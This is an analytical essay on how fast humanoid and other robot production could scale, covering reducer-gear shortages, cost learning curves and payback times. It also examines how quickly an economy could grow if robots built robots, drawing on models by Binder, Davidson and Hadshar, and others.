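Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so the largest number in the table has little to do with manual labor. Humanoid production is growing fastest, and if the trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt that it will continue, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand could level off long before the robots are useful enough for factory owners to want them.

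### Shipments and prices in late 2026

Growth has slowed a little since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and predicts over 50,000 for the full year. That would be about three times the 2025 total, which means shipments would be doubling roughly every seven months. Makers shipped another 16,000 or more in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's latest count.

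Other counts differ widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted only 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same period, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. The market leader, AgiBot, includes robots with a human-like torso on wheels, but its rival Unitree says these aren't humanoids, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

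According to Counterpoint's breakdown in the same article, entertainment took 33.6 percent of the robots, and research and data collection took 27 percent. Manufacturing and logistics together took under 18 percent, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent, but the two firms may not disagree. If entertainment counts as a commercial use, Counterpoint's figures also come to about 70 percent.

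Small humanoids, such as Unitree's child-sized G1, are already cheap. The G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and the company's R1 Air at 29,900 yuan ($4,300), while comparable non-Chinese robots cost from $30,000 to over $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. But the consulting firm McKinsey estimates in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* that the parts alone for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000.

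American buyers may have to pay more for humanoids. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* reports that the United States has banned imports of Chinese ones, and SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

### New factories and converted ones

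Even with unlimited orders, a robot maker would need factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if funding were unlimited, but at least two years in most Western countries. An American company could save time by converting a car plant, which takes six to ten months.

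Tesla is replacing the lines that made its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, with a line for its Optimus robots. Removing the car lines took 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). In October 2026, the company announced its first production-quality Optimus robots. It designed the line to make a million a year, or about 20,000 a week, but Elon Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. Tesla still has to get some 10,000 components and production details right, finish developing the hands and cope with limited supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. The company has published neither a price nor the number of robots built, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus : en production à Fremont*.

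Other makers are expanding from a much smaller scale. Figure says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At that rate, it could make at most 8,760 a year. 1X plans to make 10,000 a year and wants to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, according to humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*.

Final assembly probably wouldn't run short of workers. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Each production worker would make roughly 80 to 250 robots a year. These figures leave out everyone who makes the parts. They also depend on a target Agility has set for its own factory, which now makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it can reach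 6,000.

### Why gears set the limit

Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful enough for many millions of robots. The reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint, is the part most likely to run out. An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque (turning force), so a reducer trades speed for torque. With a 100:1 reducer, the motor turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets nearly a hundred times the motor's torque. Arms typically use ratios between 50:1 and 160:1, according to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). Legs often use 5:1 to 10:1, so the joint can give way a little when a foot hits the ground.

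The gears must fit together very closely. If a shoulder has a tenth of a degree of slack, a hand 60 centimeters away can be off by a millimeter. Manufacturers therefore work to tolerances of micrometers. They have had little reason to build large factories for so few robots.

A humanoid needs a reducer at every major joint, usually 20 to 40. The design that Denain and Rivière use for their estimate has six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Output of strain wave gears, a compact type used in wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million.

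That design has fairly simple hands. According to McKinsey, Tesla's latest Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, though Denain and Rivière count about 50 in each hand. If each of McKinsey's 50 hand actuators needed a strain wave gear, on top of the 12 gears implied by Denain and Rivière's figures, current output would be enough for only about 190,000 robots a year. Finger gears are also much smaller than the others, so existing suppliers might not have the equipment to make them.

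Simple grippers avoid this problem and are good enough for much warehouse work. The shortage would be worst for robots with the dexterous hands that awkward repairs may require.

Reducer suppliers can expand, since they don't need facilities like a chip factory's clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. Other parts would then become scarce. Current production could supply torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull, for 1.5 million. McKinsey is more worried about roller screws than about strain wave gears, because few companies make the screws and designers have few substitutes for them.

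### If demand surged at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand suddenly surges. They assume that humanoid production will be about 200,000 a year by then, with the doubling time lengthening to nine months. The 2026 figures fit this well. Shipments of 16,000 in a quarter amount to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring that to roughly 200,000 by the end of 2027.

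They then look at how quickly production grew in past emergencies. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from barely growing to growing 4.65-fold a year. Similar accelerations would bring humanoid production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Their estimate from factories and parts is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They conclude that companies could clearly build 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Between 5 and 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

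The scenario assumes that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run everything, and it excludes robots that build other robots. It also assumes a huge leap in what robots can do. Market forecasters who don't assume such a leap expect far fewer humanoids. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million a year by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000.

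### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gets a much larger number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He imagines car plants switching to making robots, as they switched to making tanks and planes in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, or 135 billion kilograms at 1,500 kilograms each. If half that capacity carried over to robots weighing 80 kilograms, the plants could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take under five years.

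Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car plant could make. A humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much as a car, but it has far more powered joints, and workers have to assemble, calibrate and test each one. Denain and Rivière compare floor space instead, and expect a square foot of factory to yield about 0.09 humanoids or 0.1 cars a year. At that rate, converting every car plant on Earth would produce about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Tesla plans to make a million robots a year in a space that used to make two low-volume car models, which is closer to Todd's ratio. But no humanoid factory has yet reached either level of output per square foot.

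The parts would be a bigger problem. At six planetary reducers per robot, a billion robots would need 6 billion, or 2,000 times what the world makes now. If each robot had a two-kilowatt-hour battery, the batteries would also take as much capacity as the world currently produces. Todd acknowledges that some input could become the bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing to check whether the conversion is feasible. He expects the increase to take much longer if companies can't use car plants. If production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion.

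Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his scenario, superintelligent systems direct every stage of the work and governments waive the rules that would slow it down. If people worked with wartime urgency but without superintelligence, he suggests that annual production would grow roughly tenfold each year, rising from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

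Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, production would take about five and a half years to reach a billion a year if it grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did in wartime, and more than eight if it grew as fast as fighter plane production. Wartime industry didn't keep up those rates for five years. Kokotajlo's superintelligence scenario requires the same 5,000-fold increase in a single year. Since a new factory takes at least six months to build even in China, there would be time for one round of construction, perhaps two. Most of the increase would have to come from converting existing plants and redesigning robots to avoid scarce parts.

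Superintelligent engineers might manage that, but we can't tell from the historical cases, because people ran all of them. The three estimates differ mostly in how much they assume superintelligence would help. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary management and count the parts. Todd measures industrial capacity by weight and guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history. Kokotajlo assumes superintelligence can remove nearly every obstacle at once. For AI without superintelligent help, Denain and Rivière's figures are the best supported, because they check whether the necessary parts would exist.

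### From $100,000 to $10,700

Making more robots should also make them cheaper. If the cost falls by a fraction r each time production doubles, then after n doublings it is

final cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^n.

Todd starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of production, as it did for solar power. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, the cost would be $100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $10,700. The result depends heavily on the rate of decline. Todd reports rates from 5 to 40 percent in other industries, which would give final costs ranging from about $60,000 down to about $600.

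How soon costs fall also depends on whether the learning curve counts doublings of annual production or of the total number ever made. Todd uses annual production, so ten doublings take it from 10,000 robots a year to about 10 million, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030. Economists usually use the total. Companies have shipped about 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, and ten doublings would bring that to about 55 million. Making that many at 10 million a year would take more than five years.

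Not every part will get cheaper at the same rate. Batteries and computer chips are already made in huge volumes for cars and electronics, and McKinsey attributes roughly 15 to 25 percent of a humanoid's cost to them. If $20,000 of the original $100,000 stayed the same and the rest followed the curve, the robot would end up costing about $28,600. Binder uses a similar figure, $30,000, and expects humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars if they are built in the same volumes as cars. Todd thinks they could eventually cost as little as $2,000, because they need only about a tenth of the materials in a car.

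Unitree's accounts give early evidence of how much the cost of humanoids falls as production grows. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, the company sold five humanoids in 2023 and shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, or about ten doublings. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports that the average price fell 72 percent, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400, but that gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) also fell, from 87.67 to 63.18 percent. These figures imply that the production cost per robot fell only 16 percent, from about 73,000 yuan to 61,000.

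Nearly all of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's margin. The baseline is only five robots, and the company had changed models by 2025. But the best-selling newer models are smaller than the original, which should have lowered the average cost. So far, falling humanoid prices are weak evidence that the robots have become much cheaper to make.

### Testing the six-week payback

Binder's $30,000 robot has to do 1,000 hours of work at $30 an hour to earn back its price. To finish in six weeks, it must work nonstop at human speed, and its owner must have $30-an-hour work for it during all 168 hours of the week. That is the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks. If the owner has only one 40-hour job to fill, the payback takes 25 weeks.

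Slower work and downtime lengthen it further. Each row below keeps the conditions of the row above unless it replaces them.

| Conditions | Net value of a week's work | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop at human speed | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| 20 hours a day | $4,200 | 7 weeks |
| A quarter of human speed | $1,050 | 29 weeks |
| Upkeep costs a third of the purchase price each year | $858 | 35 weeks |
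| One person at $30 an hour helps 12 robots | $508 | 59 weeks |
| The robot spends half its shift cooling down | $158 | 190 weeks |

The upkeep figure is Todd's assumption. He expects a robot to last three years, or 156 weeks, so the one in the last row would wear out before it paid for itself. He estimated that electricity would cost only about three cents an hour, but thought running the AI could initially cost as much as $10 an hour, falling about threefold each year. A robot working at a quarter of human speed does only $7.50 worth of work an hour, so with computing at $10 it would lose money even if its body were free. After two years of the decline he expects, computing would cost about $1.10 an hour.

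Cheaper hardware would help a lot. At $10,700, the robot in the last row would pay for itself in 38 weeks, not counting the cost of computing. Wages matter just as much. Where labor costs $6 an hour, a $30,000 robot working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does $210 worth of work a week, only $18 more than its upkeep. So even if companies could make enough robots, they would probably sell them first where wages are high, and people would keep doing much of the mining and manufacturing elsewhere.

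### Fewer robots than workers, and simpler ones

A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does 35 hours' worth of human work a week, a little less than one full-time worker. If factories made 10 million such robots a year and each lasted three years, the fleet would level off at 30 million and do the work of about 26 million people. Denain and Rivière say that billions of people do physical work, and 26 million is less than 3 percent of even one billion. At human speed, the same fleet could replace about 105 million people.

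Sustaining AI takes less labor than running the whole economy. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, so 30 million robots could in principle be roughly enough. But the robots would have to be able to do those people's jobs, and their owners would have to assign them to that work instead of to whichever employer paid most.

Simpler robots have a head start. Factories made 570,000 robot arms in 2025, enough for 285,000 two-armed robots on wheels, which is 18 times the number of humanoids. Many of those arms are too heavy for a moving base, and existing customers wanted them, but companies already know how to make arms in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that a surge in demand could shorten the doubling time for mature products like arms to 10 to 16 months. After three years, annual production would reach roughly 3 to 7 million arms, enough for about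 1.4 to 3.5 million two-armed robots. Arms would then lose most of their lead over humanoids, but only because this method projects from their slow past growth. Arm production might grow faster if robots could use those arms for many new jobs.

Production of four-legged robots could grow even faster, because they need fewer small precision reducers than humanoids. Denain and Rivière's central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. These robots are already useful for inspection, but most would need an arm to repair anything.

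Replacing a humanoid's legs with wheels would save most of its planetary reducers, since those mainly go into load-bearing joints. That alone might not lift the limit of 500,000 robots a year, because the elbows would still need cycloidal reducers, which run out at the same point. Designers would also have to use another type of gear in the elbows or build some robots with one arm. Makers could then reserve the scarce leg gears for robots that have to climb.

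## How fast could an economy grow if robots built robots?

Denain and Rivière's production estimates leave out robots that build other robots. Today a second steel mill is of little use without a second crew. If factories could build robots to do the crew's work, their output could go into more factories and more robots, and growth would compound into an industrial explosion.

Robots could build more robots without any single robot being able to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large array of machines in many factories, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which can reproduce only as a group. A humanoid that assembles humanoids needs motors, and the motors need copper wire, so the group has to include a wire mill, a smelter, a mine and a power station. The machines in the group can have any shape. The speed of growth depends on how long the group takes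 to duplicate everything in it. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, with people doing most of the building.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate treats American manufacturing as one enormous factory and asks how long it would need to produce its own worth in new equipment:

years to reproduce = value of buildings and equipment / value added per year.

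Value added is the value of the factories' output minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. For 2022, Davidson and Hadshar use 5.4 for the buildings and equipment and 2.6 for value added. Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.1 years.

Their summary table inverts this ratio, which would give six months, but the worked examples in their text are correct. They also give both figures in billions of dollars when they almost certainly mean trillions, though the ratio is the same in either unit. Binder's posts on the subject, which draw on the same official accounts, put all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must own more than one five-thousandth of that.

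Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out the cost of labor. They expect running factories day and night to more than offset the cost of labor, and they guess that better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four. That brings their estimate to a year or less, but much of the reduction comes from the guess about management. The ratio also covers only manufacturing, although the mines and power stations that supply it would have to grow too. It also leaves out compounding, which would shorten the time. If new machines start making machines as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles in about 1.4 years instead of 2.1, before allowing for wear.

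The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the robot works three times as many hours as the average worker and is twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar figure, $250,000 a year for a robot in a $50,000 job.

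The time a robot takes to pay for itself doesn't account for the cost of the factory needed to build more robots. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years, they would have to recover it five times as fast for the robot population to double every two years, and 24 times as fast for it to double every five months. Factories also take a year or two to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then suggest halving it, because human cognitive work might make up half the cost of a robot and AI might do that work for almost nothing.

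They trust this method less than the first, and rightly, because it depends on robots that match very productive people around the clock. At the same wage, a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day would need almost three years to earn back $100,000. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that new robots don't have to be paid for out of existing robots' earnings. With returns this high, outside investors would pay for more robots until factories were building them as fast as they could.

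Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their main text that the first doubling takes about a year, but at the end of their appendix they conclude that it takes "a few years". Most of the reasons they list just before the second figure, such as help from human workers and existing factories, point toward a shorter time. The exception is the precedent of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years while demand was strong. One to three years seems a fair reading.

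### An economy with two industries

Binder tracks what factories buy from one another, which neither estimate does. The data come from input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other.

Suppose an economy has 300 identical machines and free labor. A machine in the machine factory makes two new machines a year, each from one load of steel. A machine in the steel mill makes one load a year. Growth is fastest with 100 machines in the factory and 200 in the mill. The mill then makes 200 loads of steel a year, the factory turns them into 200 machines, and the growth rate is 200/300, or 0.667 a year. If new machines start work at once in the same proportions, the stock doubles in 1.04 years (ln 2 / 0.667).

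The need to run a steel mill slows growth. If all the machines could work in the factory, where each makes two more a year, the stock would double in about four months. Growth also depends on how the machines are divided at the start. If only 20 of the 300 machines were in the factory at first, it could make new machines at a rate of just 40 a year, and the economy would have to build up the factory before it could grow at full speed.

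The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, the output of every good has to be at least ρ times the amount that producers use as input, and the fastest possible growth comes from the mix of activities that allows the largest ρ. In Binder's version, x is a list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

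Ax is what industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Consumption is zero. Solving the equation gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

### What the American tables imply

In a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder bases his calculations on 2017 data for 398 American industries. He assumes that robots and AI replace every worker while production methods stay the same. AI models helped him throughout and largely wrote the appendices, which he describes as less polished than the main text.

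The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Factories keep current hours | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Every machine runs every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing replace labor at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
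| New equipment takes 1 month to start work, and buildings take 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output, as in a standard savings model | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. He gets similar results for other rich countries. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from about 5 percent of output to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent.

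The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that better methods could make growth faster still. It removes offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets industries return to older methods that use more labor and fewer machines. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could beat a modern one with five if robots and computing cost only 8 percent of a worker's wage, though the robots would have to fit jobs designed for human bodies. With such changes, the paper estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

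### Do expensive robots slow growth?

In his essay, Binder claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. On the figures published in his posts, that claim is too strong. If factories run day and night, the tenfold increase cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the economy doubles in 18 months instead of 10.5. At current hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. He may have changed the model between the posts and the essay, since the essay's model has 402 industries and the posts' has 398.

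Even if robots cost ten times as much, growth slows by much less than a factor of ten, because most production still goes into the machines they run. In the two-industry example, suppose the robots that run each machine cost 5 percent as much as the machine. Adding a machine then takes as much production as 1.05 machines did before, and growth falls from 0.667 to 0.635 a year. At ten times the price, the robots cost 50 percent as much as the machine, growth falls to 0.444, and the doubling time rises from 13 months to 19.

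Binder's figures follow almost the same rule. Growth is 0.85 a year with free labor and 0.79 with his standard costs, as if replacing labor added 7.6 percent to the cost of expansion. If replacing labor cost ten times as much, it would add 76 percent, and growth would be 0.85 / 1.76, or 0.48 a year, close to the 0.46 he reports.

The rule also gives a rough idea of how much a robot's shape matters. Suppose humanoids cost twice as much as wheeled robots that do the same work. Even if robot bodies accounted for the entire 7.6 percent, with nothing left for computing, choosing humanoids would lengthen the doubling time only from 10.5 months to 11.3. A delay of two or three years before robots could do the work would matter far more. So a robot's shape probably has more effect on when fast growth starts than on how fast the economy then grows. Humanoids could bring the start forward if they can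 work in existing factories before companies rebuild those factories for other machines. But waiting for humanoids would delay it if their gears or hands took years to get right.

This conclusion would be weaker if robots did much less work for their price than Binder assumes. If his $30,000 robot worked at a quarter of human speed and spent half of a 20-hour shift cooling down, each hour of useful work would cost about nine times as much as in his model. If the same robot cost $100,000 instead, each hour would cost about 30 times as much. The rule would then give a doubling time of 2.7 years, again if bodies account for the whole 7.6 percent. The doubling time would be even longer if robots wore out quickly.

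Computing could also be more expensive than Binder expects. He assumes that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores the possibility that physical work needs much more, because robots have to perceive and react in real time. In its example, an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, almost 300 times what Binder's figure implies. If available computing grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If computing doubled every year, machines would take over the physical task after 27 years. In a reply to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth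 a great deal, but he expects them to fall quickly.

A bigger weakness is that Binder's tables can't show shortages of particular parts. He models robot manufacturing as a blend of the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical industries, with factories like car plants. The precision gears that limit humanoid production are lost in those averages, and advanced chips may be too. One commenter thought that doubling chip production every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder doubts it, but said he hadn't investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger industry.

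### Why the first doubling takes several years

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. For that rate of growth, the American economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool plants, much like the example that starts with 20 machines in the factory. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to get from the current mix to the right one without letting consumption fall.

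He measures progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and it is the slowest essential industry to expand. Machinery output doubles within months. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if factories keep their current hours, or 2.4 years if they run day and night. Allowing for construction time and ordinary saving raises the 2.4-year estimate to between four and five years. The next doubling takes about half as long. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

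These are the best times a planner with full knowledge of every industry could achieve. Real companies would make mistakes and take longer. But the model starts when robots and AI can already do every job, and an economy may have shifted toward automation and heavy industry before then, which would give it a head start.

Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to speed up growth by converting existing factories. In Binder's model, reusing old buildings and equipment makes energy output double at most a few months sooner, because people still need most of them and some, such as houses, are of little use for generating power. Conversion could still help the first robot factories, as at Tesla's car plant in Fremont.

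### Energy and ore

Energy is probably the most serious physical limit. Binder calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most oil reserves. Coal could last much longer, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate. Switching to nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 10.5 months to about 17, and switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to about 18. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable solar power. Binder agreed, and larger batteries would slow growth further.

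The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast an energy supply could reproduce. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Nothing that depends on such panels can grow faster than they can replace that energy. With current methods, a solar power industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment and everything that went into it. Binder sketches a system of thin, short-lived panels that could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, even counting storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines. Energy would then no longer prevent annual doubling, but the design includes panels that nobody yet makes at scale.

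Minerals matter less because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Copper is the hardest case. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would push them to 0.15 percent ore, where each ton of copper takes more than three times as much mining equipment. Slightly below that grade, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it could jump a hundredfold or more. But aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, so a copper shortage would change designs before it stopped growth. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

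### Construction time

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. If capital produces a fraction c of its own value each year and new capital takes τ years to start work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = c × e^(−gτ).

With c = 0.8 and a delay of half a year, growth is about 0.6 a year. Doubling c to 1.6 raises growth only to 0.98 a year, because the same delay lowers the growth rate more in a faster-growing economy.

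Binder counts only about half the construction time as delay, since builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last. In his main model, if buildings take an average of two years to come into use, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which still means doubling in 17 months. He expects AI and robot crews to cut construction to between three and six months, but concrete still needs time to harden, and a new chip factory still has to adjust its processes before most of its chips work.

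In the third part of his series, Binder leaves out the waiting lists for turbines and transformers, because an order in a queue isn't yet under construction. That makes sense for an economy that has settled into steady growth. But at the start of a boom, everyone would want the same few machines, and waiting for them could take longer than building them.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the spread of robots but doubts that it can stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one state bans it, the investment moves to a neighboring state, and a country that holds back lets its rivals get richer and better armed.

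One of his calculations supports this. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of American output into a separate automated economy, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent. A small group of determined investors could therefore eventually get the same result. But the calculation treats all goods as interchangeable and assumes that the group can buy whatever it needs. A country that welcomed robots but had no access to advanced chips would have to build a chip industry first, and a few governments together might be able to block it from getting the chipmaking machines. Permits could also delay individual power lines and mines even if no one decided to ban growth, whereas Binder's faster estimates assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delay.

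He argues that slow adoption would add only a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways. That comparison suits software better than robots. A company can put an AI model to desk work in an afternoon, but a robot has to be bought, delivered, insured and repaired, and Lee's sidewalk delivery robots failed to spread even though they worked. A delay of a few years also matters to anyone who wants to know how long AI will depend on people.

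### Economists' objections

Most economists expect growth far slower than an annual doubling. One widely cited forecast by a Nobel laureate put AI's contribution at about 1 percent of American GDP over a decade. Binder attributes that low figure to the assumption that AI stays at its 2023 abilities. A model from RAND, an American research institute, has the economy growing 3.8 percentage points a year faster through 2045 if AI systems act as autonomous agents than if they remain tools. Binder argues that people who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Both points seem right. Input-output tables can show how fast an automated economy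 could grow, but they contain no evidence about when robots will be able to run it.

Binder estimates growth in physical output, while economists measure growth in GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year in world GDP. Binder's estimate with household consumption and factories running day and night is about 38 percent a year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. If machines made steel almost free, steel production could double every year while its contribution to GDP shrank. Physical output is the better measure of whether AI can build its own power stations and chips.

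Another objection is that consumers wouldn't buy goods as fast as robots could make them. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which would be enough demand for at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on governments and companies that wanted more factories regardless of consumer demand, perhaps to outproduce a military rival.

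The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more basic objection. In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts, because the other tasks, the "weak links", hold it back. This limits growth only while there are tasks machines cannot do, and Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find in *Data-Driven Automation* that the last of those tasks may be automated very slowly. In that paper's model, growth still becomes explosive once the economy can keep accumulating capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

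## What if machines can do almost every job but not all of them?

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1 to 5 percent of most jobs for a long time. Binder doubts that this would limit growth much, because workers freed from 19 of every 20 tasks could move to the remaining one, allowing production to grow 20-fold.

These forecasts are more compatible than they look, since Lee also expects production to grow, though he doubts that people will become unnecessary. He and Binder disagree about how long the gap will last. Binder expects AI to close it before workers run short. Lee recalls that Waymo's driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take.

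The gap might even be permanent. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* proves that some people will keep doing an essential physical task forever if replacing them would take more computing than the world will ever have. But nobody knows how large either amount is.

### How far output can rise

Binder's 20-fold figure assumes that production follows a fixed recipe, in which every product needs the same amount of every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more flexible model. In a simplified version, where all tasks count equally, output is

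Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, the proportions can vary somewhat, but every task is still essential. For example, a data center can install extra servers instead of having a technician replace each one that fails, but it will eventually need repairs.

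Suppose people start out spread evenly over all the tasks, so that every yᵢ is 1 and output is 1. Machines then take over everything except a share h of the tasks, and do unlimited amounts of what they have taken over. Since σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the machines' enormous yᵢ values add nothing to the average. Only the human tasks still count:

Y = (h × y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = y × h^(−σ/(1−σ)).

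If workers can't change tasks, y stays at 1 and output can rise by a factor of at most h^(−σ/(1−σ)). If they can all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/h times as many workers, so y is 1/h and the maximum factor is h^(−1/(1−σ)). This term also appears in Jones and Tonetti's formula for labor productivity.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ | Ceiling if workers can move | Ceiling if they can't |
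|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 20-fold | No rise |
| 5% | 0.3 | 72-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 5% | 0.5 | 400-fold | 20-fold |
| 1% | 0 | 100-fold | No rise |
| 1% | 0.3 | 720-fold | 7.2-fold |
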